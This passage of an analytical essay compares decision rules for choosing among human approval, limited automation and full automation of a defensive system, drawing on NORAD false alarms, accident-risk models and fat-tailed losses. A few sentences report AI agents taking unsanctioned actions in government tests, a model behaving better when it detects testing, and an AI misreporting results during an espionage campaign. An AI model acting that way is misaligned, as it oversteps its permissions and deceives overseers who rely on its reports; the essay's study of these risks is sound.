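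RAND's summary of the paper presents an argument from Cold War history and mentions no formal robust decision-making analysis. Such an analysis could be useful because resilience might fail in some futures, for example if one country gained a decisive lead faster than others could adapt. Models of the AI race examine that possibility. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes somewhat closer to the method by using four scenarios for the costs of AI accidents and misuse. Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one.

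### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed a related method called *info-gap analysis*, in which a planner works out how wrong an estimate can be before an option becomes unacceptable. He recommends it for defence in *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making* (Ben-Haim, 2015). He advises planners to identify the goals they can't do without, then choose the option that would achieve them across the widest range of surprises.

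Suppose *p* is 20% and the expected loss may not exceed 25. Full automation has an expected loss of 2 + 10,018*q*, so it meets this requirement if *q* is at most 0.23%. Limited automation has an expected loss of 9.6 + 60.4*q*, so it meets the requirement if *q* is at most about 25%, a limit more than a hundred times as high.

Human approval has an expected loss of 20 whatever *q* is, so errors in *q* don't affect it, and it is the most robust of the three. This changes if the defender wants an expected loss below 20. Human approval can't meet a limit of 15, but limited automation meets it if *q* is at most about 9%, and full automation if *q* is at most 0.13%. Only full automation can meet a limit of 5, and only if *q* is below about 0.03%.

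The defender is usually unsure about *p* as well. Suppose the best estimates are 20% for *p* and 1 in 1,000 for *q*, and the true values may exceed both by the same factor. With the limit back at 25, human approval stays acceptable until that factor reaches 1.25, full automation until about 2.1, and limited automation until about 3. Limited automation is therefore now the most robust option.

In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and persistent critic of info-gap, proves that info-gap's robustness model is a simple case of maximin. In the maximin version, the planner picks an option and a distance from the estimate, and an opponent then picks the worst values within that distance. The planner's score is the distance if the option still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Info-gap selects the option with the highest guaranteed score,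 as maximin does.

This need not trouble someone who likes maximin, and info-gap avoids one of maximin's difficulties, because the defender doesn't have to decide in advance how bad things could get. Sniedovich's other criticism is more damaging. In *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, on his website, he explains that the model suits small changes around a good estimate, but its supporters recommend it when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast.

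The worked example supports him. If the initial estimate of *q* is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, full automation is acceptable until the true values are about 150 times the estimates (with *p* capped at 100%). Limited automation is still acceptable only until they are about 3 times the estimates, so full automation becomes the info-gap choice. NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by more than the factor of 100 between these two initial estimates, so the method could not have settled a dispute like theirs.

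### Hidden weights and missing failures

Robust decision-making is less exposed to this problem, since the futures can cover the whole range. But counting futures gives each the same weight, much as if they were equally likely, so the result depends on how analysts space them. In the 24 futures, the values of *q* are spaced by factors of ten, and full automation meets the limit of 25 in two-thirds of them. If the values were evenly spaced between one in a million and one in ten, nearly all would be above 1 in 400, and full automation would meet the limit in only about 2% of futures. A defender who refuses to put probabilities on *q* can therefore still introduce them through the choice of spacing.

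The result also depends on the acceptable level. If the defender lowers it from 25 to 8, limited automation meets it in only 11 futures, while human approval and full automation each meet it in 12. Limited automation looked most robust at 25 but is narrowly last at 8, even though the threat and the system are the same.

Popper's partial answer is that the method is meant only to inform a choice. Leaders can see where each plan fails and apply their own views about which futures are credible or most worrying. This is a good reason to publish the conditions under which each plan fails instead of only a score. But when no option succeeds in every future, leaders still have to decide which failures matter more.

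A harder problem is that no model includes failures nobody has thought of. In all 24 futures, a fault under limited automation does only 50 units of harm. Suppose many small actions could combine to do 1,000 units. Limited automation would then meet the limit of 25 in 19 futures instead of 23, and at a *p* of 20% it would tolerate a *q* of only 1.5%. Running more futures would not reveal this if they all used the figure of 50.

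Planners can look for such mistakes with *assumption-based planning*, an older RAND technique that Popper recommends using early in a decision. They identify the plan's load-bearing assumptions, those that would undermine it if wrong, then decide what early signs to watch for and how to prepare in case an assumption fails. For the defender, one such assumption is that small actions can be reversed. Engineers could test it by trying to cause serious damage with permitted actions alone. They may still miss something, which is another reason to cap the damage a fault can do, whatever its cause.

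### Automating further only when the threat rises

A plan can also be robust because it changes as conditions change. Popper distinguishes an *adaptive plan* from improvising a Plan B when trouble starts. In an adaptive plan, the planners decide in advance which signals to watch and how to respond to each, often as "if–then" statements. For a *q* of 1 in 1,000, the defender could keep human approval while *p* is below about 3%, use limited automation up to about 28%, and switch to full automation above that.

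Suppose *p* is 1% in nine years out of ten and 50% in the tenth, and the defender always knows which kind of year it is. The table compares five plans by their average expected loss per year. The last column assumes that *q* rises to 1 in 100 in the dangerous years.

| Plan | *q* always 1 in 1,000 | *q* rises in dangerous years |
|---|---|---|
| Always human approval | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Always limited automation | 4.3 | 4.4 |
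| Always full automation | 10.6 | 19.6 |
| Human approval, then limited automation | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Human approval, then full automation | 2.4 | 11.4 |

If *q* stays the same, switching from human approval to full automation is the best plan. But there are good reasons to expect *q* to rise in a crisis. The system would be taking drastic actions it has rarely taken before, in unfamiliar conditions, while an enemy tried to deceive it. The operators would also be adjusting to a new mode under pressure, and confusion about the mode contributed to the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003. Full automation is the better choice in the dangerous years only if *q* is below about 1 in 620 during those years. Switching to limited automation instead would avoid most of the loss if things went wrong, in exchange for giving up 0.6 units a year if they didn't.

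The signals may also fail when the defender needs them. Montoya and Kemp point out that an enemy could blind early-warning satellites with ground-based lasers. They say it is unclear what would then happen to the requirement that satellites and radar agree before a launch. A network defender who relies on signs of an intrusion to trigger more automation has a similar weakness, because a skilled intruder may hide or fake those signs.

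Adaptive plans are safer when the signal to change course develops slowly. Montoya and Kemp would give up the option to launch early but bring it back if Russian forces improved enough to threaten most of the silos and American submarines also became vulnerable. Such changes would probably take years, which would leave time to test the warning system and train crews. A defender who may have to switch to a more automated mode within hours can't do that work during the crisis. Regular exercises in that mode would help, and so would a rule that the system returns to human approval after a set time unless someone renews its permissions.

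## Whether the probabilities of attack and of failure can be known

Expected value requires figures for the chance of an attack, *p*, and the chance of a fault, *q*, while the basic forms of minimax regret and maximin require neither. A defender's choice of rule therefore depends partly on how well anyone can estimate *p* and *q*. Nuclear missile warning is a useful test case, because analysts have tried for decades to calculate its chance of failure and the American military once released figures on its alarms.

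### Two false alarms within 27 minutes

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, watches for missiles with infrared satellites and ground radars. Around 1980, officers handled a possible attack in up to three stages. First, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. If an attack still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but the United States is not known to have held one.

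Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. The number of display conferences on possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, for a total of 999. There were only six threat assessment conferences, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. Marsh attributed the rise in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for holding a conference.

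None of the 999 alarms came from a real attack. If they were a representative sample, a defender could be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such alarms are real. This estimate helps in deciding how much evidence to require before responding, but it applies only to peacetime. In a crisis, an alarm could be much more likely to be real.

Under launch on warning, a report from one type of sensor is enough to fire. Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms of this kind and put their rate at one a year, so the expected wait for an accidental war would be at least a year. She called this a lower bound because a false alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president. (NORAD's figures cover seven years, not the six she divided by, so the bound should be about 14 months.)

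Launch under attack requires both types of sensor to report an attack, so two false alarms would have to overlap. A land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to arrive, and Marsh allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order. The later false alarm would therefore have to start within 27 minutes of the earlier one. If false alarms occur at random, on average once a year, the chance of this is about

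27 ÷ (365 × 24 × 60) = 27 ÷ 525,600 = 0.000051.

With one false alarm a year, such a pair would occur about once every 19,467 years (525,600 ÷ 27). This interval is also a lower bound, because the calculation includes pairs in which both alarms come from the same type of sensor. For missiles fired from submarines, which arrive sooner, the window is nine minutes and the interval is 58,400 years.

The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, because the number of pairs rises with the square of that rate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, gives a higher rate. NORAD told the senators that equipment failures might send out false data two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. At three a year, the wait falls to about 2,200 years.

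The estimate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. In a model published in 1984, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every display conference on a possible threat. With the 255 conferences of 1983, Marsh's formula would give a pair of false alarms about three times a year. Marsh objected that NORAD did not use the term that way, and many of those conferences would never have reached the president. The change of definition alone alters the estimate by a factor of about 65,000.

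### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Marsh also assumed that false alarms are independent. Suppose 1 in 100 false alarms has a common cause that makes both types of sensor appear to report an attack. At one false alarm a year, such a double false alarm would happen about once a century. Common causes would produce double false alarms more often than coincidence does if they accounted for more than about 1 false alarm in 19,467.

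Six alarms are too few to rule this out. Even if none of the six had such a cause, the share of all alarms that do could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, which would mean a false confirmation about every two and a half years. The causes of individual alarms are therefore more informative than the number of alarms. Hart and Goldwater list the causes for the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980.

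| Date | What happened | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch | Sensor |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated data showed a mass attack | NORAD's computer system |
| 15 March 1980 | One of four Soviet training missiles had an unusual range of possible targets | Judgement of a real launch |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip inserted false numbers of missiles into messages | Communications equipment |

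Marsh's statement that the sensor sites showed no launch in any of the six cases is wrong for at least two of them. In October 1979 the radar itself indicated a launch. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, got a call about it at four in the morning and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

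The missiles in the March 1980 warning were real. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told his superior that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A real launch can trigger both satellites and radars, so requiring warnings from both gives little protection against misjudging where a missile is going.

The alarm of November 1979 is harder to interpret. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that test software simulating an attack had inexplicably fed the regular warning display, and calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape into a live computer, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. An engineer who cannot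 reproduce a fault has little basis for estimating how often it will recur.

Accounts also differ on whether the simulated attack would have passed a check with the sensor sites. Marsh says the sites reported no launch, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* agrees that the radars detected no attack. Other Union of Concerned Scientists material says that, six minutes after American forces went on alert, leaders decided against retaliation when satellite data failed to confirm the attack. But the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning appeared, that an attack was under way. If these accounts are all correct, the sensors contradicted the warning, but not everyone immediately concluded that it was false.

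Several command posts' screens showed the same November warning because NORAD's system had automatically sent it to them all. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and some radars reported directly to all four main command posts, while data from every other sensor reached the other three posts only through NORAD. A fault at NORAD could therefore look like agreement among several sensors until somebody checked the direct reports or called the sites.

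Those direct reports worked well in June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and a faulty chip changed some zeros to twos. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, saw two missiles on their display and then more. But the direct reports showed no missiles, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the pattern did not fit an attack. Everyone concluded within minutes that the data were false. This incident supports Marsh's confidence in a second type of sensor.

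It does not support her assumption that false alarms arrive at random. The same fault recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the cause, and another false alert had occurred on 28 May. The count of six also depends on officers' decisions. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Three days later the false data were almost identical, but officers handled them without such a conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Marsh's figures therefore include the 3 June incident but not the 6 June one.

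She also wrote that there had been no false alarms since 1980. In the year she wrote this, auditors from GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, testified that false events had not stopped (GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). They thought American forces had earlier come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", whereas Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. Both views can be right, because bomber crews twice started their engines in June 1980, but a launch would have required many more steps.

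Starting the engines was much like limited automation, because duty officers had standing orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, and the crews could shut the engines down again. Mistakes therefore did little harm, even though nobody knew how often they would happen.

Having two types of sensor is less of a safeguard in a crisis. In an appendix to their 2013 study, Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who found that NORAD gave intelligence about an enemy's intentions the same weight as satellites or radar. Any two of the three could justify high confidence that an attack was under way, so fear of war and one false alarm might have been enough. NORAD could also treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so an equipment failure might have counted as evidence.

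Common causes of failure weaken any expected-value calculation that gets a tiny probability by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. They favour robust decision-making, because an analyst can vary the share of false alarms that have a common cause and see which conclusions still hold. One conclusion that holds is that launch under attack leads to fewer accidental launches than launch on warning, unless every false alarm affects both types of sensor. But launch under attack may also prevent a response to a real attack. Marsh calculated that if radar took nine and a half minutes to confirm a submarine launch, the president would have no time left to decide.

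### A model with wider limits

Barrett and colleagues used Marsh's data in their fault-tree model of accidental war between the United States and Russia. They assume that in calm periods leaders consider launching only after a more serious warning, usually one supported by two types of sensor, but that in a crisis an unresolved report from one type may be enough. The model also includes cases where one country mistakes nuclear terrorism for an attack by the other.

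Each uncertain input has a range of values. A computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the annual probability of accidental war each time. The model was run once under the assumption that a false alarm could cause a launch at any time, and once under the assumption that it could do so only in a crisis.

| When a false alarm can cause a launch | Mean annual probability | Median | 90% interval |
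|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the interval is 350 times the lower end in the first row and 5,000 times in the second. Someone comparing the risk of accidental war with the benefit of a faster response would get very different answers depending on which end they used.

Much of the width comes from inputs for which almost no evidence exists. Nobody has observed how often leaders would launch on a serious false warning in a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For calm periods they use one case, from 1995, when Russian leaders considered whether a Norwegian research rocket was an American missile and did not launch. If every probability was equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after *n* cases without a launch is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), so one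 case gives an average of one in three. This is a consistent way to reason from one observation, but the result depends more on the starting assumption than on the evidence.

The model also treats threat assessment conferences differently from Marsh's. Marsh counted them as unconfirmed alarms, so no single one could start a war under a policy of launching only when both sensors report an attack. Barrett and colleagues treat them as serious enough that any one might reach the president. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Marsh's figure of 19,467 years and their median, which is equivalent to about one accidental war in 110 years. Neither treatment fully fits the incidents of 1979 and 1980, since one involved a real launch and another involved no sensor report.

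Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to particular figures. For example, in their model, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. The median annual probability would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if false alarms are dangerous at any time, and from 0.3% to 0.03% if they are dangerous only in a crisis. Keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time would roughly halve the risk.

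Comparisons like these favour robust decision-making because they do not require knowing the total risk. Deciding whether to have a fast launch option at all is harder because it depends on that total. As a check on their estimates, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental war rule out only annual probabilities above about 8%, at 95% confidence. Their estimates are well below that limit, but many other estimates would be too.

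### When the calculation may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offer a general reason to distrust very small calculated probabilities. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), they discuss assurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not cause a global disaster. An argument may show that a disaster is almost impossible, but the argument itself may contain a mistake. The probability of disaster is therefore

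(probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

Marsh's figure of 1 in 19,467 a year depends on an assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this assumption is badly wrong, and that the annual probability of a false confirmation would then be 1 in 100. That possibility adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is about twice the risk she calculated. The total annual risk becomes about 1 in 6,600.

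In the worked example, the same reasoning can change the choice. Suppose engineers calculate a *q* of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis is flawed, in which case *q* is 1 in 10. Overall, *q* is then about 1 in 990, which gives full automation an expected loss of 12.1, compared with 9.7 for limited automation. Lowering the engineers' figure to one in a billion would barely change this result, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that they are wrong.

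A critic can reply that the two new figures are guesses, and the choice does depend on them. If a flawed analysis meant a *q* of 1 in 10, full automation would remain the better choice only while the chance of a flaw was below about 0.75%. If it meant a *q* of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a flaw could be as high as 76%. The argument shows that a defender has to know how badly the analysis could fail as well as what it predicts, but it does not establish that automated defences are dangerous.

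A supporter of expected value can accept all of this and become more cautious without adopting another rule. It is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on a strict probability limit, such as the 1968 limit of 1 in a billion for nuclear weapons, because a calculation can meet that limit even when the chance of an error in the calculation is millions of times larger.

### How many trials would be enough

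Testing gives a defender evidence about *q* that does not depend on a theory of how the system works. If the chance of a fault in each trial is *q*, the chance of *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *q* is below some value, the defender needs enough trials that a system with that value would pass them all less than 5% of the time. For a *q* of 1 in 1,300, this requires

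*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1/1,300) ≈ 3,900.

A trial here is a year of operation, because *q* is an annual probability.

| Choice supported | *q* must be below | Trials needed without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Limited automation over human approval | About 17% | 16 |
| Full automation over human approval | About 1 in 560 | About 1,700 |
| Full automation over limited automation | About 1 in 1,300 | About 3,900 |

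A single fault would raise the requirement in the last row to about 6,200 trials. Organisations that share their records could gather sixteen comparable years, but probably not 3,900. A defender could therefore have enough evidence for limited automation long before having enough for full automation.

The number of fault-free years needed also depends on the decision rule. A defender who uses expected value needs only the average estimate of *q* to be low enough. If every value of *q* was equally likely at the start, about 1,300 years without a fault would suffice, and a defender with good engineering evidence might need far fewer. A defender who applies minimax regret or maximin to a range of probabilities needs a trustworthy upper limit on *q*, which takes closer to 3,900 years. In both cases the trials must be independent and resemble the conditions the system will face.

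The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how a defender can overcount trials. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, but at 95% confidence, four successes rule out only failure rates above about 53%. Each update went to millions of computers, but they all received the same file, so they did not provide millions of independent tests. Similarly, running one program on 3,900 networks for a year might be little more than a single trial of any flaw they share.

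Tests of AI agents have the opposite problem, because they can produce failures quickly but in conditions unlike normal use. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were a random sample, the 95% interval is roughly 4% to 15%, and even its lower end is far above 1 in 1,300.

But 8% is not a suitable value for *q*. Testers often choose situations likely to expose bad behaviour, and a deployed system may have narrower permissions and other software checking its actions. An unsanctioned action may also do no harm, whereas a fault under full automation in the worked example causes a loss of 10,000 units.

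The rate in deployment could be higher or lower than in tests. A test run covers one task, while *q* covers a year. If a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious fault on each task and carried out 1,000 independent tasks a year, its annual *q* would be about 10%. A model might also behave better if it can tell that it is being tested.

This evidence is more useful for deciding whether a danger is real than for measuring it. Agents have now been observed acting without authority, so a precautionary rule that ignores merely imagined dangers can be applied to this one. The evidence also gives a defender using minimax regret a reason to keep a faulty system on the list of possible states. It is much less useful for calculating expected value, because the defender still needs to know how often such actions would happen in service and how much damage they would do.

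### The chance and speed of an attack

The probability of an attack is also hard to know. No country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so there is no frequency to measure. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the chance of a crisis is most likely 2% a year, counting the Cuban missile crisis as the single clear case in about 50 years. Network defenders have many more attacks to count, but some intrusions go undetected, and past attacks may be a poor guide to what new tools make possible.

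In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. At its busiest, the AI made several requests a second. It also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

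This is good evidence that an attacker can automate most of an intrusion, and that a defender who approves every response by hand may fall behind. It is little help in estimating *p*, because Anthropic can see how people use its own model but not attacks that use other software, and one campaign does not show how often a particular network will face something similar. The damage may also come more slowly than the requests, since a spy can spend weeks inside a network before taking anything important.

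Choosing between limited and full automation does not require a precise *p*. The two break even at a *q* of about 1 in 5,000 if an attack is impossible and about 1 in 330 if it is certain. Not knowing *p* at all therefore leaves the break-even point uncertain by a factor of about 15, whereas NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the shuttle's failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

Faster attacks could also do more damage before anyone responds. Suppose they double the loss from an attack, from 100 to 200 under human approval and from 40 to 80 under limited automation. Full automation still keeps the loss to 10 when the system is sound. With *p* at 20%, the break-even probability of failure between limited and full automation rises from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 640. The defender would still need almost 2,000 years of representative operation without a fault to be 95% confident that the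 true probability is below that.

The case for limited automation over human approval becomes much stronger, because the break-even chance of a fault rises from about 17% to 31% a year. An expected-value calculation reflects this evidence even when *p* is only a rough estimate, and robust decision-making can do so by including more futures with fast attacks. Maximin still selects human approval, as it does for any size of attack.

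## Fat tails: when extreme losses dominate the average

The worked example fixes the harm from a fault under full automation at 10,000 units. In practice, one fault might lock a few accounts and another might shut down a hospital. If these losses have a fat tail, the defender's choice may depend on faults that nobody has seen.

### Replacing the fixed loss with a Pareto distribution

The standard model of a fat tail is the *Pareto distribution*, or power law. Suppose every fault under full automation does at least 1,000 units of harm. The chance that it does more than *x* units is

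(1,000 ÷ *x*)^*a*,

where the exponent *a* controls how quickly large losses become rare. When the loss *x* becomes ten times as large, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of 100 if the exponent is 2, but only by a factor of 10 if the exponent is 1.

If *a* is above 1, the average harm *M* is 1,000 × *a* ÷ (*a* − 1). If *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because the sum grows without limit as it includes rarer and larger losses. Full automation has an expected loss of 2 + (*M* + 18) × *q*, which equals that of human approval when *q* = 18 ÷ (*M* + 18).

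| Exponent | Average harm from a fault | Break-even *q* with human approval | Break-even *q* with limited automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 0.6% | 0.26% |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| 1.01 | 101,000 | 0.018% | 0.0075% |
| 1 or below | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

A fat tail doesn't always count against automation. At an exponent of 2, the average harm is well below the original 10,000, so the defender can accept a less reliable system. But the average rises ninefold as the exponent falls from 1.1 to 1.01. At 1 or below, a defender who uses expected value must reject full automation unless a fault is impossible.

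Past faults are a poor guide to the average harm when the exponent is close to 1. At 1.1, half of the average comes from faults that do more than a million units of harm, and only about 1 fault in 2,000 is that bad. A defender with records of 100 faults would have a 95% chance of having seen no fault that bad, and the average in the records would then typically be half the true average or less. The exponent is also hard to estimate. If 20 faults gave an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.6, which allows an average anywhere from about 2,700 units to infinity.

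### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this difficulty arises whenever people have to learn about disasters from limited data. He considered a society that doesn't know how much its consumption will grow or shrink. Suppose growth follows a bell curve, in which extreme outcomes are very rare. People have to estimate its width from past data, and the true curve could always be wider than they estimate. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution whose tails shrink only as a power law.

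People also value an extra unit of consumption more as they become poorer. As disasters get worse, this value rises faster than their probability falls in the utility functions economists usually use. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, whatever finite amount of data the society has. Taken literally, this result means that the society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures.

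Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and set a floor under consumption based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If the society values survival at 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of current consumption, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1%. The *dismal theorem* is that the expected value grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises. Nobody knows the right value for a civilisation, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on a guess at that value.

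A cap on losses has the same effect in the worked example. Suppose the exponent is 1 and no fault can do more than one billion units of harm. The average harm is then about 13,800, and raising the cap tenfold adds only about 2,300, so a defender could be wrong about the cap by a factor of ten and still make nearly the same choice. (These figures leave out losses above the cap. Counting them as exactly one billion raises the first average to about 14,800.)

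At an exponent of 0.5, the average harm is about one million with the same cap, and raising the cap tenfold roughly triples that average. If *q* is 1 in 200,000, full automation has an expected loss of about 7 with the lower cap and 18 with the higher one. Limited automation has an expected loss of 9.6 in both cases, so the defender's choice depends on which cap they assume.

### Nordhaus's reply

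The economist William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simplified version to show that a fat tail alone does not produce the infinity. The expected value of extra consumption stays finite as long as people's aversion to risk, measured on the usual scale, is less than one plus the exponent of the tail.

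Nordhaus estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and from a second set of economic disasters. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the infinity would arise only if risk aversion were at least 4, whereas Weitzman had used 2 as a plausible value. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which would cut off the tail.

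These are good reasons to doubt that the theorem applies to climate change in its extreme form. But the output figures come from wars and crises in single countries, which could usually trade with or get help from the rest of the world, so the figures are weaker evidence about a disaster that affects every country at once.

Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by capping losses or cutting off the tail, but objected that the answer then depends on where they set the cap or cutoff. He still wanted economists to do cost-benefit analysis, as long as they showed how the results change under different assumptions about extremes.

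Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If nobody can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, the harm they cause should not affect the choice between policies, because it is the same under all of them. This helps the defender in one row of the worked example, where an attack on a faulty system adds the same damage under human approval and full automation. The defender can ignore that damage when comparing the two, however large it is. The harm from the fault itself still matters to the choice, because it occurs only if the defender automates.

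### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Nordhaus proposed a way to test how much the tail matters. Officials deciding how close to a fault people may build could first plan only for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. They could then lower the cutoff to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, repeating the analysis each time. If the safe distance stops changing, they can ignore rarer earthquakes, but if it keeps growing, there is no best policy.

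The next table applies this test to the average harm from a fault.

| Faults left out | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1,940 | 5,100 | 6,900 | 1 million |
| Worst 1 in a million | 2,000 | 7,900 | 13,800 | 1 billion |
| Worst 1 in a billion | 2,000 | 9,300 | 20,700 | 1 trillion |

At an exponent of 2, leaving out the worst faults barely changes the average. At 1.1, the average approaches 11,000 as the defender counts rarer faults, but so slowly that even the worst billionth of faults accounts for 15% of it. At 0.5, nearly all of the average comes from the rarest faults the defender still counts.

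Nordhaus thought it unreasonable to let extremely unlikely catastrophes govern a choice. With the utility functions Weitzman used, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even if it were far below one in a trillion trillion. Nordhaus preferred to treat the loss of nearly all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. If the worst possible loss is a billion units, a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds only one unit to the expected loss.

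A simpler response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, but Weitzman considered such cutoffs arbitrary. They can also be dangerous, because small chances add up. A defender who ignored a thousand different one-in-a-million faults would ignore a total chance of about 1 in 1,000, enough to rule out full automation in the original example.

The quality of the evidence is a better reason to treat small probabilities differently. Astronomers know enough about asteroids to say that an impact of the size expected once in a hundred million years has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening in the next two centuries. Weitzman put the chance of more than 20°C of warming over a similar period at about 1%, though he called his estimates "unbelievably crude". He worried much more about the warming, partly because there was so little evidence to limit how bad it could get. He compared it to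 the Cuban missile crisis, and thought people had been right to worry about nuclear war then, even though nobody could have calculated its probability.

A defender with some evidence that a fault could be catastrophic can reasonably choose limited automation to avoid the tail without first determining the tail exponent, because doing so adds at most 7.6 units a year. If limited automation did nothing against attacks, avoiding the tail would mean returning to human approval, which adds as much as 18 units.

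### War deaths and attack warning

War death tolls have some of the fattest tails ever measured. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson plotted the frequency of deadly conflicts against their death tolls on logarithmic axes, and the points fell close to a straight line, as they would under a power law. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, report that the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman estimated an exponent of 0.41 in 2003. Their own estimate was 0.70, based on 91 wars between states and 199 within states from 1816 to 2007.

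Both exponents are below 1, so the average death toll would be infinite if there were no limit on how many people a war could kill. The world's population sets a limit, but the average still depends heavily on the exponent. If every war kills at least 1,000 people and none can kill more than eight billion, the average is about 270,000 deaths at an exponent of 0.70 and about 8 million at 0.41.

A power law with an exponent below 1 is a valid probability distribution, although its expected loss is infinite unless losses are capped. Standley and colleagues, of the US National Defense University, mistakenly concluded that it is invalid because the area under the curve showing the chance of exceeding each death toll is infinite. That area is the average death toll, and the total probability is still 1.

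They replaced it with a *log-gamma* distribution, which has a finite average, and fitted it to the deaths suffered by individual states. They took this as evidence that the curve eventually becomes steep enough for larger wars to stop adding more to the average, and reported a slope of −3.0 between 100 million and one billion deaths. But the two probabilities they give imply a slope of only about −1.06, which is barely steep enough.

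Under the new distribution, larger wars still account for more expected deaths. Standley and colleagues estimated that NATO countries should expect about 12,000 deaths a year from wars that kill 1 to 10 million people, 23,000 from wars that kill 10 to 100 million, and 35,000 from wars that kill 100 million to a billion. The pattern reverses only at death tolls above the world's population. Their data end at 10 million deaths, so the two largest figures are extrapolations.

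Standley and colleagues then used the likelihood-ratio test for acting on an alarm to work out when NATO should launch its bombers on warning of a missile attack. The bombers can turn back if the alarm is false, but the enemy may see them take off and launch its own weapons. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate would justify launching if the retaliation could reach any scale, because the harm from a mistaken launch would then have no limit. But they thought a likelihood ratio of about 6 would be enough for a known, limited attack in which satellites confirmed ten incoming missiles that could each kill up to a million people.

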